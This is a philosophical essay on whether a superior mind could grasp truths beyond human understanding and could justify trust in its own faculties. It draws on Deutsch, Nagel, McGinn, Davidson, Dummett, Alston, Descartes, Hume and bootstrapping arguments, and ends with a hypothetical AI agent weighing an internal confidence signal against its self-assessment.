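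*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* also objects that giving people much larger memories would create a different kind of intelligence. This is partly a dispute about words. A woman with a notebook is still a woman, but if her brain were a million times bigger, she would be one of the superior minds in question. Deutsch can say that humans could become such minds, but not also that humans as they are now could understand whatever such minds understand.

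Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it, as with the clerk who works through a trillion steps without knowing what they mean. One participant in the discussion imagined going back to teach his kindergarten self how semiconductors work. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols, but he would not have known why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out a step he had forgotten. Likewise, imitating a superior mind on paper would not let a person share its thoughts.

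Deutsch's defenders answer that he never said computing and explaining were the same, and the passages in the discussion support them. But if the two are different, the universality of computation doesn't show that humans can explain everything, and he has to rely on the comparison with Persephone.

The comparison with the supernatural is unconvincing, because something humans cannot explain may still have an explanation. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, and nobody infers that it is supernatural. Deutsch might answer that chimpanzees cannot explain anything, while humans have crossed a threshold beyond which a creature can explain everything. Humans have explained things as different as earthquakes, inheritance and starlight, which supports his view, but we would also expect this of a creature that had not yet reached its limits.

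The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, sided with Rees. He argued that our brains evolved for reproducing, not for understanding black holes. He thought quantum mechanics had already taken physicists past their limits, because they accept it for working and not for making sense. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan asked whether an account that hardly any other physicist finds compelling is really an explanation. It could be, since an unpopular explanation can be right. But Horgan was right that people can make extremely accurate predictions with a theory and still disagree about what it means.

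### Tools and other people

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argued that pessimists about human understanding confuse two possible limits. What they called representational closure would leave us unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world, while imaginative closure would leave us with a theory we couldn't grasp intuitively.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but it is easy to count its edges. Slide a square at right angles to itself and it sweeps out a cube. The cube has the four edges of the square in its old position, the four in its new position, and one more traced out by each of the four corners, which makes 12. Slide a cube in a fourth direction and the same reasoning gives

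12 + 12 + 8 = 32.

Someone who follows the argument that a tesseract has 32 edges knows a fact about an object she can't imagine. A superior mind that could picture a tesseract would see all the edges at a glance, but she would not need to rely on that mind for the number.

Boudry and colleagues also objected that pessimists consider only a single, unaided brain. Instruments make up for missing senses, and computer models can do climate calculations that no scientist could do in her head. It took thousands of people and an enormous machine to find the particle called the Higgs boson. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery, but together the physicists do. People can keep combining tools, mathematics and collaboration in new ways, and Boudry and colleagues saw no definite limit to what this could achieve.

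The lamp example shows why collaboration helps and where it can fail. If one person can see the first ten switches and another the last ten, neither knows whether the lamp is on until they tell each other "odd" or "even". This works because they already know the rule, so they know what to tell each other. But two scientists in different fields might each hold half of a discovery and have no reason to speak. A single mind that held both halves would be more likely to notice that they fit together.

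Boudry and colleagues told a story about extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors noted that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and concluded that they would never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. The prediction was wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then. The story is a good warning against confident pessimism, but it is weaker as evidence of what humans will understand in the future. The history of science includes only problems that people solved or at least noticed, so it would omit any truth that was completely closed to humans.

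A process can also go on for ever without reaching everything, just as counting through the even numbers never reaches 7. Boudry and colleagues conceded that some areas of reality might never be fully represented. They thought science was more likely to slow down than to stop, and compared this to sinking into a swamp instead of hitting a wall. But a slowdown may be enough to produce a large gap between what humans and a faster mind could discover. If every major discovery took twice as much effort as the last, the thirty-first would take about a billion times as much as the first.

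Boudry and colleagues were also optimistic about intuition. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, but after years of practice physicists often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Metaphors also help, because people can build one on another. The physicist Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The idea that planets orbit the sun had once seemed bizarre, and Newton had made it easier to accept by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. So an explanation that baffles everyone today may not baffle later generations. This may not work for every explanation, and Boudry and colleagues allowed that there might eventually be theories that nobody can grasp.

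### Concepts that humans could never form

Tools and colleagues would be less useful if humans lacked a concept they needed and had no way to acquire it. Thomas Nagel defended this possibility in the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere*, and Edward (2009) reconstructed his argument in *Nagel on Conceivability*. People with a permanent mental age of nine will never understand certain truths that other adults understand, including much of mathematics. There could be beings as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people, and those beings might understand truths that we never could.

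Nagel meant truths that nobody could learn to understand without much better mental faculties, not just things we haven't thought of yet. A woman who has never seen or heard of snow can't think that it is snowing, but she can learn to, so her limitation is not the kind he meant. His argument doesn't depend on superior beings existing. If everyone with a mental age above nine died tomorrow, the theorems that the survivors could not follow would still be true.

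Deutsch could reply that most nine-year-olds grow up, so more memory and practice may close the gap between them and adults. He could also say that the existence of two levels of understanding does not prove that there is a third. But Nagel claimed only that there might be truths closed to humans, so he doesn't have to show that a third level exists, only that we can't rule it out.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but that doesn't make electrons any less real or any more mysterious in themselves.

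McGinn also described a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived. It could not form the concept of an atom, because atoms are too small to see. It might still notice that ice melts and salt dissolves, and wonder why, but it could never understand the correct explanations, because they involve atoms. He called this a Humean mind, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought human minds work this way. McGinn thought Hume was wrong about us. But he also thought our minds must work in some particular way, and that we can't assume it will let us solve every problem we can notice.

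He thought that we can't solve the problem of how brains produce consciousness, though he was sure that some natural property of the brain explains it. Looking inwards tells us about our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, while studying the brain seems to tell us only about cells, chemicals and electric currents. He also argued from the example of bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. If we knew exactly how brains produce experiences, we would know how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and then, he claimed, we would also know what those experiences are like. But we can't know that, because we don't have them, so it seems that we can't know exactly how brains produce experiences either.

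The argument about bats is doubtful. Broad's archangel could learn from people's reports which brain states go with the smell of ammonia, and still not know what ammonia smells like. Its understanding would be incomplete, as McGinn would say, but the archangel seems to lack the experience rather than the theory that connects the experience to the brain. *Mysteries and Scandals* (Pérez, 2005) also finds McGinn's main arguments for closure inconclusive.

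McGinn's other evidence was how deeply the problem baffles us. Boudry and colleagues replied that quantum mechanics is baffling too, and physicists have an excellent theory of it. They also argued that McGinn could not know that consciousness is closed to us unless he knew a great deal about consciousness, which he said we can't. This second objection is not quite fair, because we could know that a certain kind of explanation is beyond us without ever having grasped one. But before McGinn can say that we will never explain consciousness, he has to know that its explanation is of that kind. He gave good reasons to think that human understanding has limits, but did much less to show that the explanation of consciousness lies beyond them.

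Although McGinn thinks human minds are very limited, he doubted in *Limits of Intelligence*, a later blog post, that any mind could surpass us as far as we surpass an amoeba. He argued that reality is limited, so a mind that understood all of it would have nothing left to figure out. He compared this to checkers, where nobody will ever be massively better than a good human player, and speculated that humans are already about nine tenths of the way to the limit.

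His list of subjects with little room for improvement also included chess, but computers now easily beat the best human players. Every beginner knows the rules of chess, but very few people can work out their consequences in a difficult position. If physics is like chess, people could know all the basic laws and still be far behind a mind that is better at deducing what follows from them.

McGinn was more convincing when he said that no amount of clever thinking would tell you what it is like to be a bat. The obstacle is a lack of experience rather than intelligence, and he accepted that giving someone the bat's experiences would remove it. A superior mind could face the same obstacle, as Broad's archangel did. McGinn also wondered whether a being with no values of its own could know what morality is. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) rejected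 the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. They expected AI systems to combine abilities far above human ones with surprising failures that few humans would share. A mind superior to ours in most respects can therefore still need to ask humans about things it cannot work out itself.

### Truths that nobody could translate

Nagel and McGinn assumed there could be truths we cannot express. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, denied that this makes sense. A conceptual scheme is a set of concepts for organising experience, and philosophers and anthropologists had often suggested that different peoples have different ones. Davidson argued that if another group's scheme were entirely different from ours, most of what the group said would have to be true but impossible to translate into our language. He then argued that we have no understanding of truth in a language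 apart from our understanding of translation.

He based this on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. As *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of university notes, explains, Tarski required any theory of truth to imply every sentence of the form

"S" is true if and only if S.

When the quoted sentence is in a foreign language, the sentence on the right has to translate it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If a superior mind uttered a sentence that nobody could translate, we could quote it on the left but would have nothing to write on the right. Davidson concluded that we don't know what we mean when we call such a sentence true.

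A defender of Davidson can add that we would also have trouble showing that the superior mind was speaking at all. If we suspected that its noises were a language, our evidence would be that certain noises go with certain objects, actions or events. People begin translating from the same kind of evidence. Without it, we would have no good reason to think the noises were a language.

The best reply is that we might translate part of what a superior mind said. We might understand its remarks about stars and metals well enough to see that it was talking, and notice that it kept using one word when it explained how it built its machines. If the machines always worked but nobody could ever discover what the word meant, we would have some reason to think its explanations were true. People with a permanent mental age of nine are in this position when they listen to engineers. They know that the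 engineers are talking and often turn out to be right, even though they can't follow the explanations.

Davidson's supporters could answer that a language can grow. English had no word for "oxygen" until the late eighteenth century, and people did not have to give up English to learn it. But if English may borrow any word at all, people can "translate" whatever the superior mind says by repeating its words, whether or not they understand them. If it may borrow only words that English speakers could come to understand, Davidson has to show that they could come to understand every word the mind uses, and the example of the permanent nine-year-olds suggests that they might not be able to.

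Edward also defended Davidson against Nagel's charge of idealism, here meaning the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. He pointed out that a sentence can be translatable into our language even if we can't understand it. He imagined a child who knows how to play chess and asks why a player has resigned. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word but can't follow the explanation, even when they demonstrate it on the board, and tests suggest that he never will. In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, the child can follow a checkmate in two moves but not in four.

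A rough count shows what the child is up against. If the losing side has about 30 legal replies each time, a complete explanation of the checkmate in two has to cover 30 replies. For the checkmate in four it has to cover

30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000

sequences. In practice most of them are easy to dismiss, but the child may not see which.

Edward rightly concluded that Davidson can consistently accept truths that we could never understand. But Deutsch thought pencil and paper could remedy the kind of difficulty the child has. With a large enough notebook, the child could check that each of the 27,000 sequences ends in checkmate. He might still not see why, in the sense of having the whole thing clear in his mind. So the example shows that a conclusion can be beyond someone's understanding even if it uses only familiar concepts and he can check every part.

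### Superhuman observers

There may also be truths that people can state but could never establish. The British philosopher Michael Dummett doubted that we can make sense of such truths. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett*, his main project was to show that the philosophy of language can resolve disputes about what is real. He held that people's understanding of a sentence must show in how they use it. People can show that they understand "there are seven apples in the bowl" by counting the apples. It is much less clear how they could show that they know what it is for a sentence to be true if nobody could ever tell whether it was.

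A run of a million sevens may occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. A long enough search would find the run if it exists, but no search could show that it doesn't, because there would always be more digits to check. A mathematician may someday settle the question with a proof, but suppose that no proof exists either way. Many people feel that there must still be an answer, because a being that could see all the digits at once would know it.

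Dummett did not think that appeals to superhuman observers help. The problem was to explain what our own understanding of the sentence consists in, and describing powers we don't have doesn't explain that. The appeal also seems circular, because saying that the being would see a definite answer assumes that the infinite sequence contains one, which is the point in dispute.

Dummett's opponents are called realists. *Truth beyond all verification* (Loar, 1987) describes them as holding that a statement's truth doesn't depend on whether we can verify it. They have a good reply about π. A student who can look for three sevens in the first page of digits already understands "run", "seven" and "digit", and she needs no new words for the claim about a million sevens. She can also reason with the claim, for instance by inferring that if there is a run of two million sevens, there is a run of a million.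 This seems to show that she understands it even if nobody will ever settle it.

Wright (1979), in *Strawson on Antirealism*, thought the realist still had more to explain. He distinguished what people know when they understand a sentence from the behaviour that shows they understand it. The student's reasoning shows that she attaches some meaning to the claim about π, but she might reason the same way if she meant only that somebody could find such a run. The realist has to point to behaviour that shows she means more. The obvious candidate is her insistence that there either is or isn't such a run, whatever anyone can prove. Dummett's followers would reply that she may be wrong to insist on it.

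Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that any truth is beyond our reach. Wright (1981), in *Dummett and Revisionism*, considered people who think that every statement is either true or false, including statements that we have no guaranteed way of deciding. They must admit that they can't guarantee that every truth is discoverable, but Wright denied that they must therefore accept that some truth might be undiscoverable. For example, before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, nobody could guarantee that it had no counterexample, even though a counterexample was never possible.

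Dummett's doubt hardly affects many of the discoveries a superior mind might make. If the mind found a run of a million sevens in π, it could say where they begin, and a powerful enough computer could check. The doubt applies to truths that humans could not recognise even with the mind's help. It also concerns observers that philosophers imagine in order to explain what a sentence means. If a real superior mind told us it had surveyed all the digits of π, we would have to decide whether to believe it, which is a different question from what the sentence means.

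### The gaps that survive

Even if these arguments are right, time still limits what humans can discover. Deutsch accepts that minds can differ in speed and memory, and Boudry and colleagues accept that progress may become slower and more expensive. A superior mind could quickly reach conclusions that humans would not reach before they died out. People could still understand or test many of these conclusions once the mind had announced them.

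A larger mind could also grasp as a whole an argument that no one person could follow from beginning to end. People can check such an argument by collaborating, but none of them would see all of it at once. Boudry and colleagues would say that the group understands the argument. That may be enough for building a bridge, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know why the conclusion is true.

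The gap in experience also remains, although the superior mind doesn't always have the advantage. More thinking will not close the gap, though a new sense organ might.

The case for concepts that humans could never form is weaker. Nagel showed that there might be some, and Davidson failed to show that the idea is senseless. But nobody has produced a convincing example, and consciousness is at best an unproven one. In a way this is unavoidable, because a person who could fully describe the missing concept would have it. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as a superior mind whose predictions kept coming true while every attempt to translate its explanations failed.

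Truths that no human could recognise under any circumstances are the most doubtful kind, because philosophers still disagree about whether it makes sense to say that any exist. Dummett's challenge has no generally accepted answer, though the example of π suggests that ordinary understanding extends further than he allowed.

In practice, it would be hard to tell whether people couldn't follow an explanation because they lacked a concept or because it was too long. A child who can't follow a chess game can't tell whether the players are using an idea he will never have or just thinking further ahead than he can. He could get a notebook and ask some friends to help. If they make progress, however slowly, then length was at least part of the problem. If even a thousand friends with notebooks make no progress, he has some reason to suspect that a concept is missing, but they may also have started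 in the wrong place.

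## Whether it could show that its own faculties are reliable

A superior mind that reached a conclusion no human could have reached might have nothing to compare it with. It could then ask how reliable the faculties behind the conclusion are. People can test a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, but a mind has to use its senses, memory and reason to test them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, a question to which an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

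### The track-record argument

The simplest argument for trusting the senses is that they have usually been right before. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set it out in roughly these steps:

1. On many past occasions, my senses indicated that certain things were so.
2. Those things were so.
3. So my senses indicated those things, and they were so.
4. So my senses were accurate on those occasions.
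5. So my senses are reliable.

Premise 1 relies on memory and on the mind's awareness of its own experiences. Step 3 only joins the two premises, step 4 follows from the meaning of "accurate", and step 5 generalises from past cases, as scientists routinely do. The difficulty is premise 2, because the mind needs a way to find out that those things were true.

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the paper that gave the problem its name, Alston used the example of someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend could check, but she would be relying on her own eyes. A camera could record the scene, but someone would have to look at the photograph. Alston also imagined an ecology advanced enough to deduce where the goldfinch was, as astronomers deduced Neptune's position before anyone had seen it, but that science would still be based on observations.

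The practical success of the senses doesn't solve this problem. People who trust their senses make good predictions, control events and mostly agree with one another, but they learn all of this by looking and listening.

The argument is epistemically circular, because nobody can use it without relying on the faculty it is meant to test. It is not logically circular, since "my senses are reliable" is not one of its premises. A superior mind might have far more observations than a human, but each one would still depend on the faculty being tested.

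### Whether the problem is only a human one

Alston thought the circle arises from the human situation, because we can learn about goldfinches only through the senses. He allowed that other beings might have another way. If a superior mind could tell where birds were without perceiving them, it could use that faculty to check its eyesight without arguing in a circle. It could also test a new faculty against its old ones, as people who get hearing aids can check what they hear against what they see.

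If a mind checked one faculty with another, it would need a reason to trust the second. Alston argued that this leads back to a circle whatever faculties one starts with, as long as there are finitely many. Voltaire's Micromegas, who has almost 1,000 senses, could check the first against the second, the second against the third, and so on, but after at most 1,000 checks he would have to rely on a sense he had already used.

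An infinite number of faculties wouldn't solve the problem either. If each witness in an endless row says that the next one is honest, they may all be honest, but they may also all be liars, since every statement would then be false. Even a mind that could listen to the whole row would not know which.

This argument doesn't depend on human biology. It rules out what Alston called full reflective justification, in which a thinker has defended a belief by argument, then defended every premise of that argument, and so on until no premise is left undefended. He compared beliefs to things we tie down with ropes. We can tie down any one of them as firmly as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use.

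Alston left open whether someone could prove the senses reliable by reasoning alone. A mind that managed this would still rely on its reason, so it would also have to show that its reason is reliable.

### Descartes's attempt

In his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes tried to show that his own faculties were reliable. He worried that God might have given him a nature that went wrong even about what seemed most evident, such as that two and three make five. To remove this doubt, he argued that God exists and is not a deceiver, and concluded that whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly was true.

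The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes needed God to guarantee that clear perceptions are true, but also needed clear perceptions to establish that there is a God, a problem known as the Cartesian circle. The objection comes from the fourth set of objections, part of which appears in *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the objections and Descartes's replies.

Descartes replied by separating what we perceive clearly now from what we remember having perceived clearly. While a woman follows a simple proof in geometry, she can't help believing it. A week later she may remember only that she proved the theorem, and can then wonder whether her mind is defective. If she knows that God is not a deceiver, she can dismiss that worry. Descartes said that an atheist can be clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but that this awareness isn't true knowledge,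 because the atheist can't answer the worry if somebody raises it.

On one interpretation of this defence, the thinker can doubt any belief once he stops attending to it, including the premises of the proof that God exists. The proof is not circular, because it does not assume that clear perceptions are true; the thinker accepts each step only because he can't help it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997) points out that the doubt then seems to return as soon as his attention wanders, and he can doubt the proof about God as easily as any other.

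Some interpreters answer that Descartes expected the proof to become unnecessary. After enough meditation, God's existence would seem as obvious as the fact that two is even, and the idea of a deceiving God would no longer make sense. Others think Descartes never meant to doubt the premises of the proof. They have to explain why one of those premises, that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, is safer from doubt than "two and three make five", which he did doubt.

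A superior mind might be able to keep a whole proof in view for as long as it liked, and so never have to rely on memory. It could then never doubt the proof. But the proof could still be wrong, since a mind with a defective nature might find false things impossible to doubt. Descartes's reply explains how a thinker could stop doubting his reason without arguing in a circle, but it doesn't show that he would be right to stop, because he would still be using his reason to judge the argument about God.

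### Hume's regress

Hume thought that honest self-criticism would destroy all belief. His argument in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, Book 1, Part 4, Section 1) begins with mathematics. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a mathematician should have only as much confidence in a new proof as her record of success allows. Her estimate of that record could also be mistaken, and so could her estimate of how well she makes such estimates. Hume argued that each new judgement must weaken the original belief a little further, until nothing is left of it.

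If each judgement multiplied her confidence by 0.99, it would fall to about 37 per cent after a hundred judgements and below 1 per cent after five hundred. Hume did not think this happens to anyone. He said that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that following a long chain of abstract doubts strains the mind too much for the doubts to affect us greatly. If he was right about how the doubts add up, a superior mind could be worse off than we are, because it might follow the whole chain without strain.

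But further doubts need not keep lowering confidence. Suppose the mathematician thinks that 90 per cent of her proofs are right, and then realises that she might have misjudged the figure. It could be too high, but it could also be too low. If the true figure is equally likely to be 85 or 95 per cent, her confidence in the next proof should be

½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.90,

which is what it was before. She has become less sure of her estimate without becoming less sure of her proof.

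Even if every doubt did lower her confidence, it might not fall to nothing, because the doubts could get smaller. If the first took away a tenth of her confidence, the second a hundredth of what remained, the third a thousandth, and so on for ever, she would end up with

0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × … ≈ 0.89.

Hume's first step is harder to reject. If a mathematician starts out certain, any error in her estimate of her own reliability must be an overestimate, so any doubt about it has to lower her confidence. A superior mind with any doubt about its own reliability would therefore have to give up certainty, but it could settle at a confidence of, say, 99.99 per cent without having to lower it further. It would still need a good reason for that figure, and if the reason is its own track record, it faces Alston's problem again.

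### Bootstrapping

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a driver called Roxanne to show what is wrong with some arguments from a track record. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge indicates, although she has no idea whether it is reliable. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

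The gauge happens to be excellent, so all of Roxanne's beliefs are true and reliably formed. Reliabilists count such beliefs as knowledge, so they seem to have to say that she now knows the gauge is reliable. Vogel thought this was absurd and called her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

Probability shows why her evidence is worthless. Write "match" for the discovery that the gauge agrees with her beliefs about the tank. The odds that the gauge is reliable change as follows:

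new odds = old odds × P(match | reliable) ÷ P(match | broken).

Roxanne based her beliefs about the tank on the gauge, so they would have matched its readings even if the needle had been stuck. The probability of a match is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so the match doesn't change the odds that the gauge is reliable.

Bondy points out in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that ordinary drivers have independent checks on their gauges, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. Suppose a good gauge rises at every fill-up and a broken one rises at only half of them, at random. Ten rises in ten fill-ups would then multiply the odds that the gauge is good by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This test is better than Roxanne's because a broken gauge would probably fail it.

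Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. Any theory that lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable seems to let them prove its reliability too easily, using what they have learned from it. Requiring them to know that the source is reliable first would prevent this, but then they could never start, because they would need another source to tell them about the first one. Sextus had raised a similar difficulty about criteria and proofs.

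Faced with this choice, several philosophers have defended some kinds of circular support. On Alston's view, a woman who sees a tree, like the dog that knew a walk was coming, doesn't also need a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. If she did, he asked, why wouldn't she need a third belief about the reliability of the first two together? At some point it must be enough that her faculties are in fact working well. So if her eyes are reliable, she can use them to gather true premises and justifiably conclude that they are reliable. Alston admitted that this would not persuade anyone who really doubted their eyes, but he thought it could help a person who already trusts her eyes in practice see that she has good reasons to.

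Alston later acknowledged that the same could be said of gazing into a crystal ball. If the ball is reliable, its record will show that it is, but that doesn't help anybody decide whether to use one. Lynch and Silva give the example of a woman called Sally. Whenever she seems to see a lake, she concludes that she is in a computer simulation and that there is no lake. Her friend Susan trusts her own eyes. If each woman checks her past beliefs by her own method, Sally's will look just as good as Susan's. Two superior minds that disagreed about everything could each find themselves reliable in this way.

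Ernest Sosa distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief that was formed reliably, while reflective knowledge also requires a coherent picture of one's own faculties and why they can be trusted. On this view, a circular argument can be useful because it helps fill in that picture. Cohen and James Van Cleve replied that the reasoning is the same as before, so reflective knowledge would be just as easy to acquire.

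Michael Bergmann thought that circular support is harmless for people who have no doubts about a faculty, and useless for people who do. A man who has begun to distrust his colour vision, for example, can't restore his confidence by looking at more colours. This seems right, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the reasoning of Roxanne, who has never doubted her gauge. Circular support would also do little for a superior mind that had seriously questioned its faculties and suspended judgement, since that mind would be in the same position as the man.

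Bondy goes further and holds that epistemically circular arguments never justify their conclusions. Readers of tea leaves can produce such arguments too, so anyone who relies on one has a strong reason to suspect that it would have reached the same conclusion even if the source were unreliable. Alston could reply that a person with good eyes has good premises, whereas the reader of tea leaves doesn't. That may be enough for the person to know that her eyes are reliable, but to verify it she would need a test that her eyes could have failed.

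### Would more faculties help?

We can partly test the senses by checking whether they contradict one another. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our vision went wrong at random, it would give us a huge number of inconsistent beliefs and we would soon notice. Our experiences mostly fit together, which is some evidence that they are not random. A mind with more faculties would have more chances to catch a contradiction, which is why Montaigne's suggestion of eight or ten senses is attractive.

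Take a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely at the start, and a mind with three independent faculties that are each right 95 per cent of the time. The chances that all three agree are:

- **All right:** 0.95³ = 0.857375
- **All wrong:** 0.05³ = 0.000125

They agree on 0.8575 of all questions, and 0.8575 ÷ 0.000125 = 6,860. So their shared answer is wrong only once in 6,860 agreements.

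Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a common fault makes all three wrong together. In the other 99 per cent of cases, they work as before.

- **All wrong:** 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.010124
- **All agree:** 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8575 ≈ 0.858925

Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 85, so the shared answer is now wrong in about one of every 85 agreements. A rare fault has made the shared answer about eighty times more likely to be wrong.

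Adding more faculties of the same kind doesn't fix this. With ten of them, a unanimous answer would be wrong about one time in 60, which is slightly worse. Without the common fault, at least one of the ten will often make a mistake of its own, so unanimous answers are rarer, but the common fault still makes all ten agree every time it occurs. The mind could go by the majority instead, but it would still be wrong whenever the common fault occurred.

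Internal cross-checks can't reveal a fault that makes all the faculties wrong in the same way, because such a fault produces agreement. If three thermometers are set by the same faulty standard and all read two degrees too high, comparing them won't reveal the error. Even three independent faculties that were each wrong 95 per cent of the time would agree exactly as often as three that were each right 95 per cent of the time. A mind that looked only at how often its faculties agreed could not tell which kind it had.

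An outside witness might help, but the mind would have to use its own faculties to understand what the witness said. A fault that turned every "yes" into a "no" would also reverse the witness's answer. The witness might notice that something was wrong even if the mind could not, and wouldn't need to be especially clever to notice it.

### When the second judgement is worse than the first

A superior mind could also have a separate faculty for reviewing its own reasoning. Philosophers call the results of such a review higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned rather than about the question being reasoned about. It seems sensible for a mind to drop a conclusion when a reliable review shows that it reasoned badly.

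Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this can be a mistake. He imagines an AI agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but can't point to an error. The agent's self-assessment, Agolli's term for the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. If the agent keeps its conclusion anyway, it is epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

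Philosophers disagree about what the agent should give up in such a case. Some think the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should drop the conclusion. Others think it should drop the mistaken judgement about its reasoning, and still others think it may rationally keep both. One practical reason to drop the conclusion is that, if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better overall by heeding them all.

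Agolli's answer is that an agent might be able to tell the difference without its self-assessment knowing how. Something in the process that decides which conclusions to keep, such as an internal signal of confidence, could respond to good reasoning, even though the self-assessment has no access to it. The self-assessment might have a different clue, such as the result of a quick check. He invents 1,000 conclusions that have all received warnings, of which 100 came from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning:

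| What the agent has | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and favourable check | 38 | 1 |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 |
| Favourable check only | 2 | 19 |
| Neither | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Out of 1,000 conclusions, it correctly approves 40 and correctly rejects 880, so it is right about 920. The agent keeps a conclusion when the signal is present, which happens 140 times. These include the 101 conclusions in the second row, which the self-assessment rejects, wrongly in 57 cases.

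If the agent gets a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each defective conclusion it keeps, it scores 95 − 45 = 50 by following the signal. If it had to obey its self-assessment, it would discard all 101 disputed conclusions and score 38 − 1 = 37. The self-assessment is right 92 per cent of the time, but most of its correct verdicts are rejections of conclusions that the agent would have dropped anyway.

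The self-assessment is still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, only one of the 39 that passed the self-assessment is defective, compared with 44 of the 101 that failed. So the agent should recheck the ones that failed before acting on them. Agolli thinks a bad review should often lead to more checking without automatically forcing the agent to change its mind.

The figures show only that this could happen. There is some evidence that AI systems contain information about their errors that they can't report. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a program that examined a language model's internal states distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model about its answers gave a score of 0.74. But a right answer can come from bad reasoning, and Agolli says no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning or found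 a current system with the combination he describes.

The conflict also doesn't show which side is mistaken. Another agent might have the same pattern of disagreements because it keeps bad conclusions that its self-assessment has correctly rejected. To find out which kind it is, an agent would need to learn how similar disagreements turned out in the past from a source other than the two conflicting judgements.

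## Whether it could know that nothing relevant escapes it

A mind whose faculties never misled it could still reach a false conclusion because it had never come across a relevant fact. To rule this out, it would have to know that it had all the relevant evidence.

### Why one missed fact can matter

Some conclusions are safe from missed facts. If every ticket in a box is red or blue, and a ticket from the box is not red, then it is blue. Nothing else that anyone learns about the ticket will stop this from following. If A ⊢ C means that C follows from A, then for any further fact B,

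if A ⊢ C, then A, B ⊢ C.

No new fact can overturn the conclusion of a valid deduction from true premises. If somebody found a green ticket stuck to the bottom of the box, that would show that one of the premises had been false all along.

Most reasoning about the world is not like this. Suppose a train has been on time on 950 of the last 1,000 weekdays, but the drivers were on strike on 20 of those days, and it was on time on only one of the 20. Going by this record,

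P(on time) = 0.95, but P(on time | strike) = 0.05.

A traveller who hasn't heard about tomorrow's rail strike can reason perfectly and still miss her appointment. If the union calls off the strike overnight, the train will probably be on time. Each new fact can reverse the effect of the last one, so a mind with 99 per cent of the relevant facts may still be far from the truth.

The traveller could turn her forecast into a deduction by adding the premise that nothing will interfere with the train tomorrow. The train is always on time when nothing interferes with it, so it will be on time tomorrow. This argument is valid, but all her doubt is now about whether the added premise is true.

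Sometimes it is easy to know that a list is complete. The primes below ten are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and anyone can rule out others by checking the remaining numbers. A person can also search a room and establish that there is no elephant in it. In both cases the searcher knows beforehand where to look and what to look for, but she knows neither when she looks for an influence that nobody has thought of.

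The conclusion about the composite number is the safest of the three samples, since it depends only on arithmetic. But if the superior mind only remembers having worked out the answer, new facts matter, because somebody might find that its memory was faulty that day.

The forecast of the ocean current is like the traveller's, with a volcanic eruption, say, in place of the strike.

The moral claim could be of either kind. Suppose the claim is that a woman was wrong to break a promise to meet a friend. This looks false when we learn that she had stopped to help an injured cyclist, and true again when we learn that two doctors were already looking after him. New facts are less likely to overturn the claim that cruelty for fun is always wrong, since it already covers every case, but the mind might still have overlooked an argument against it.

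### Could an all-knowing mind know that it is one?

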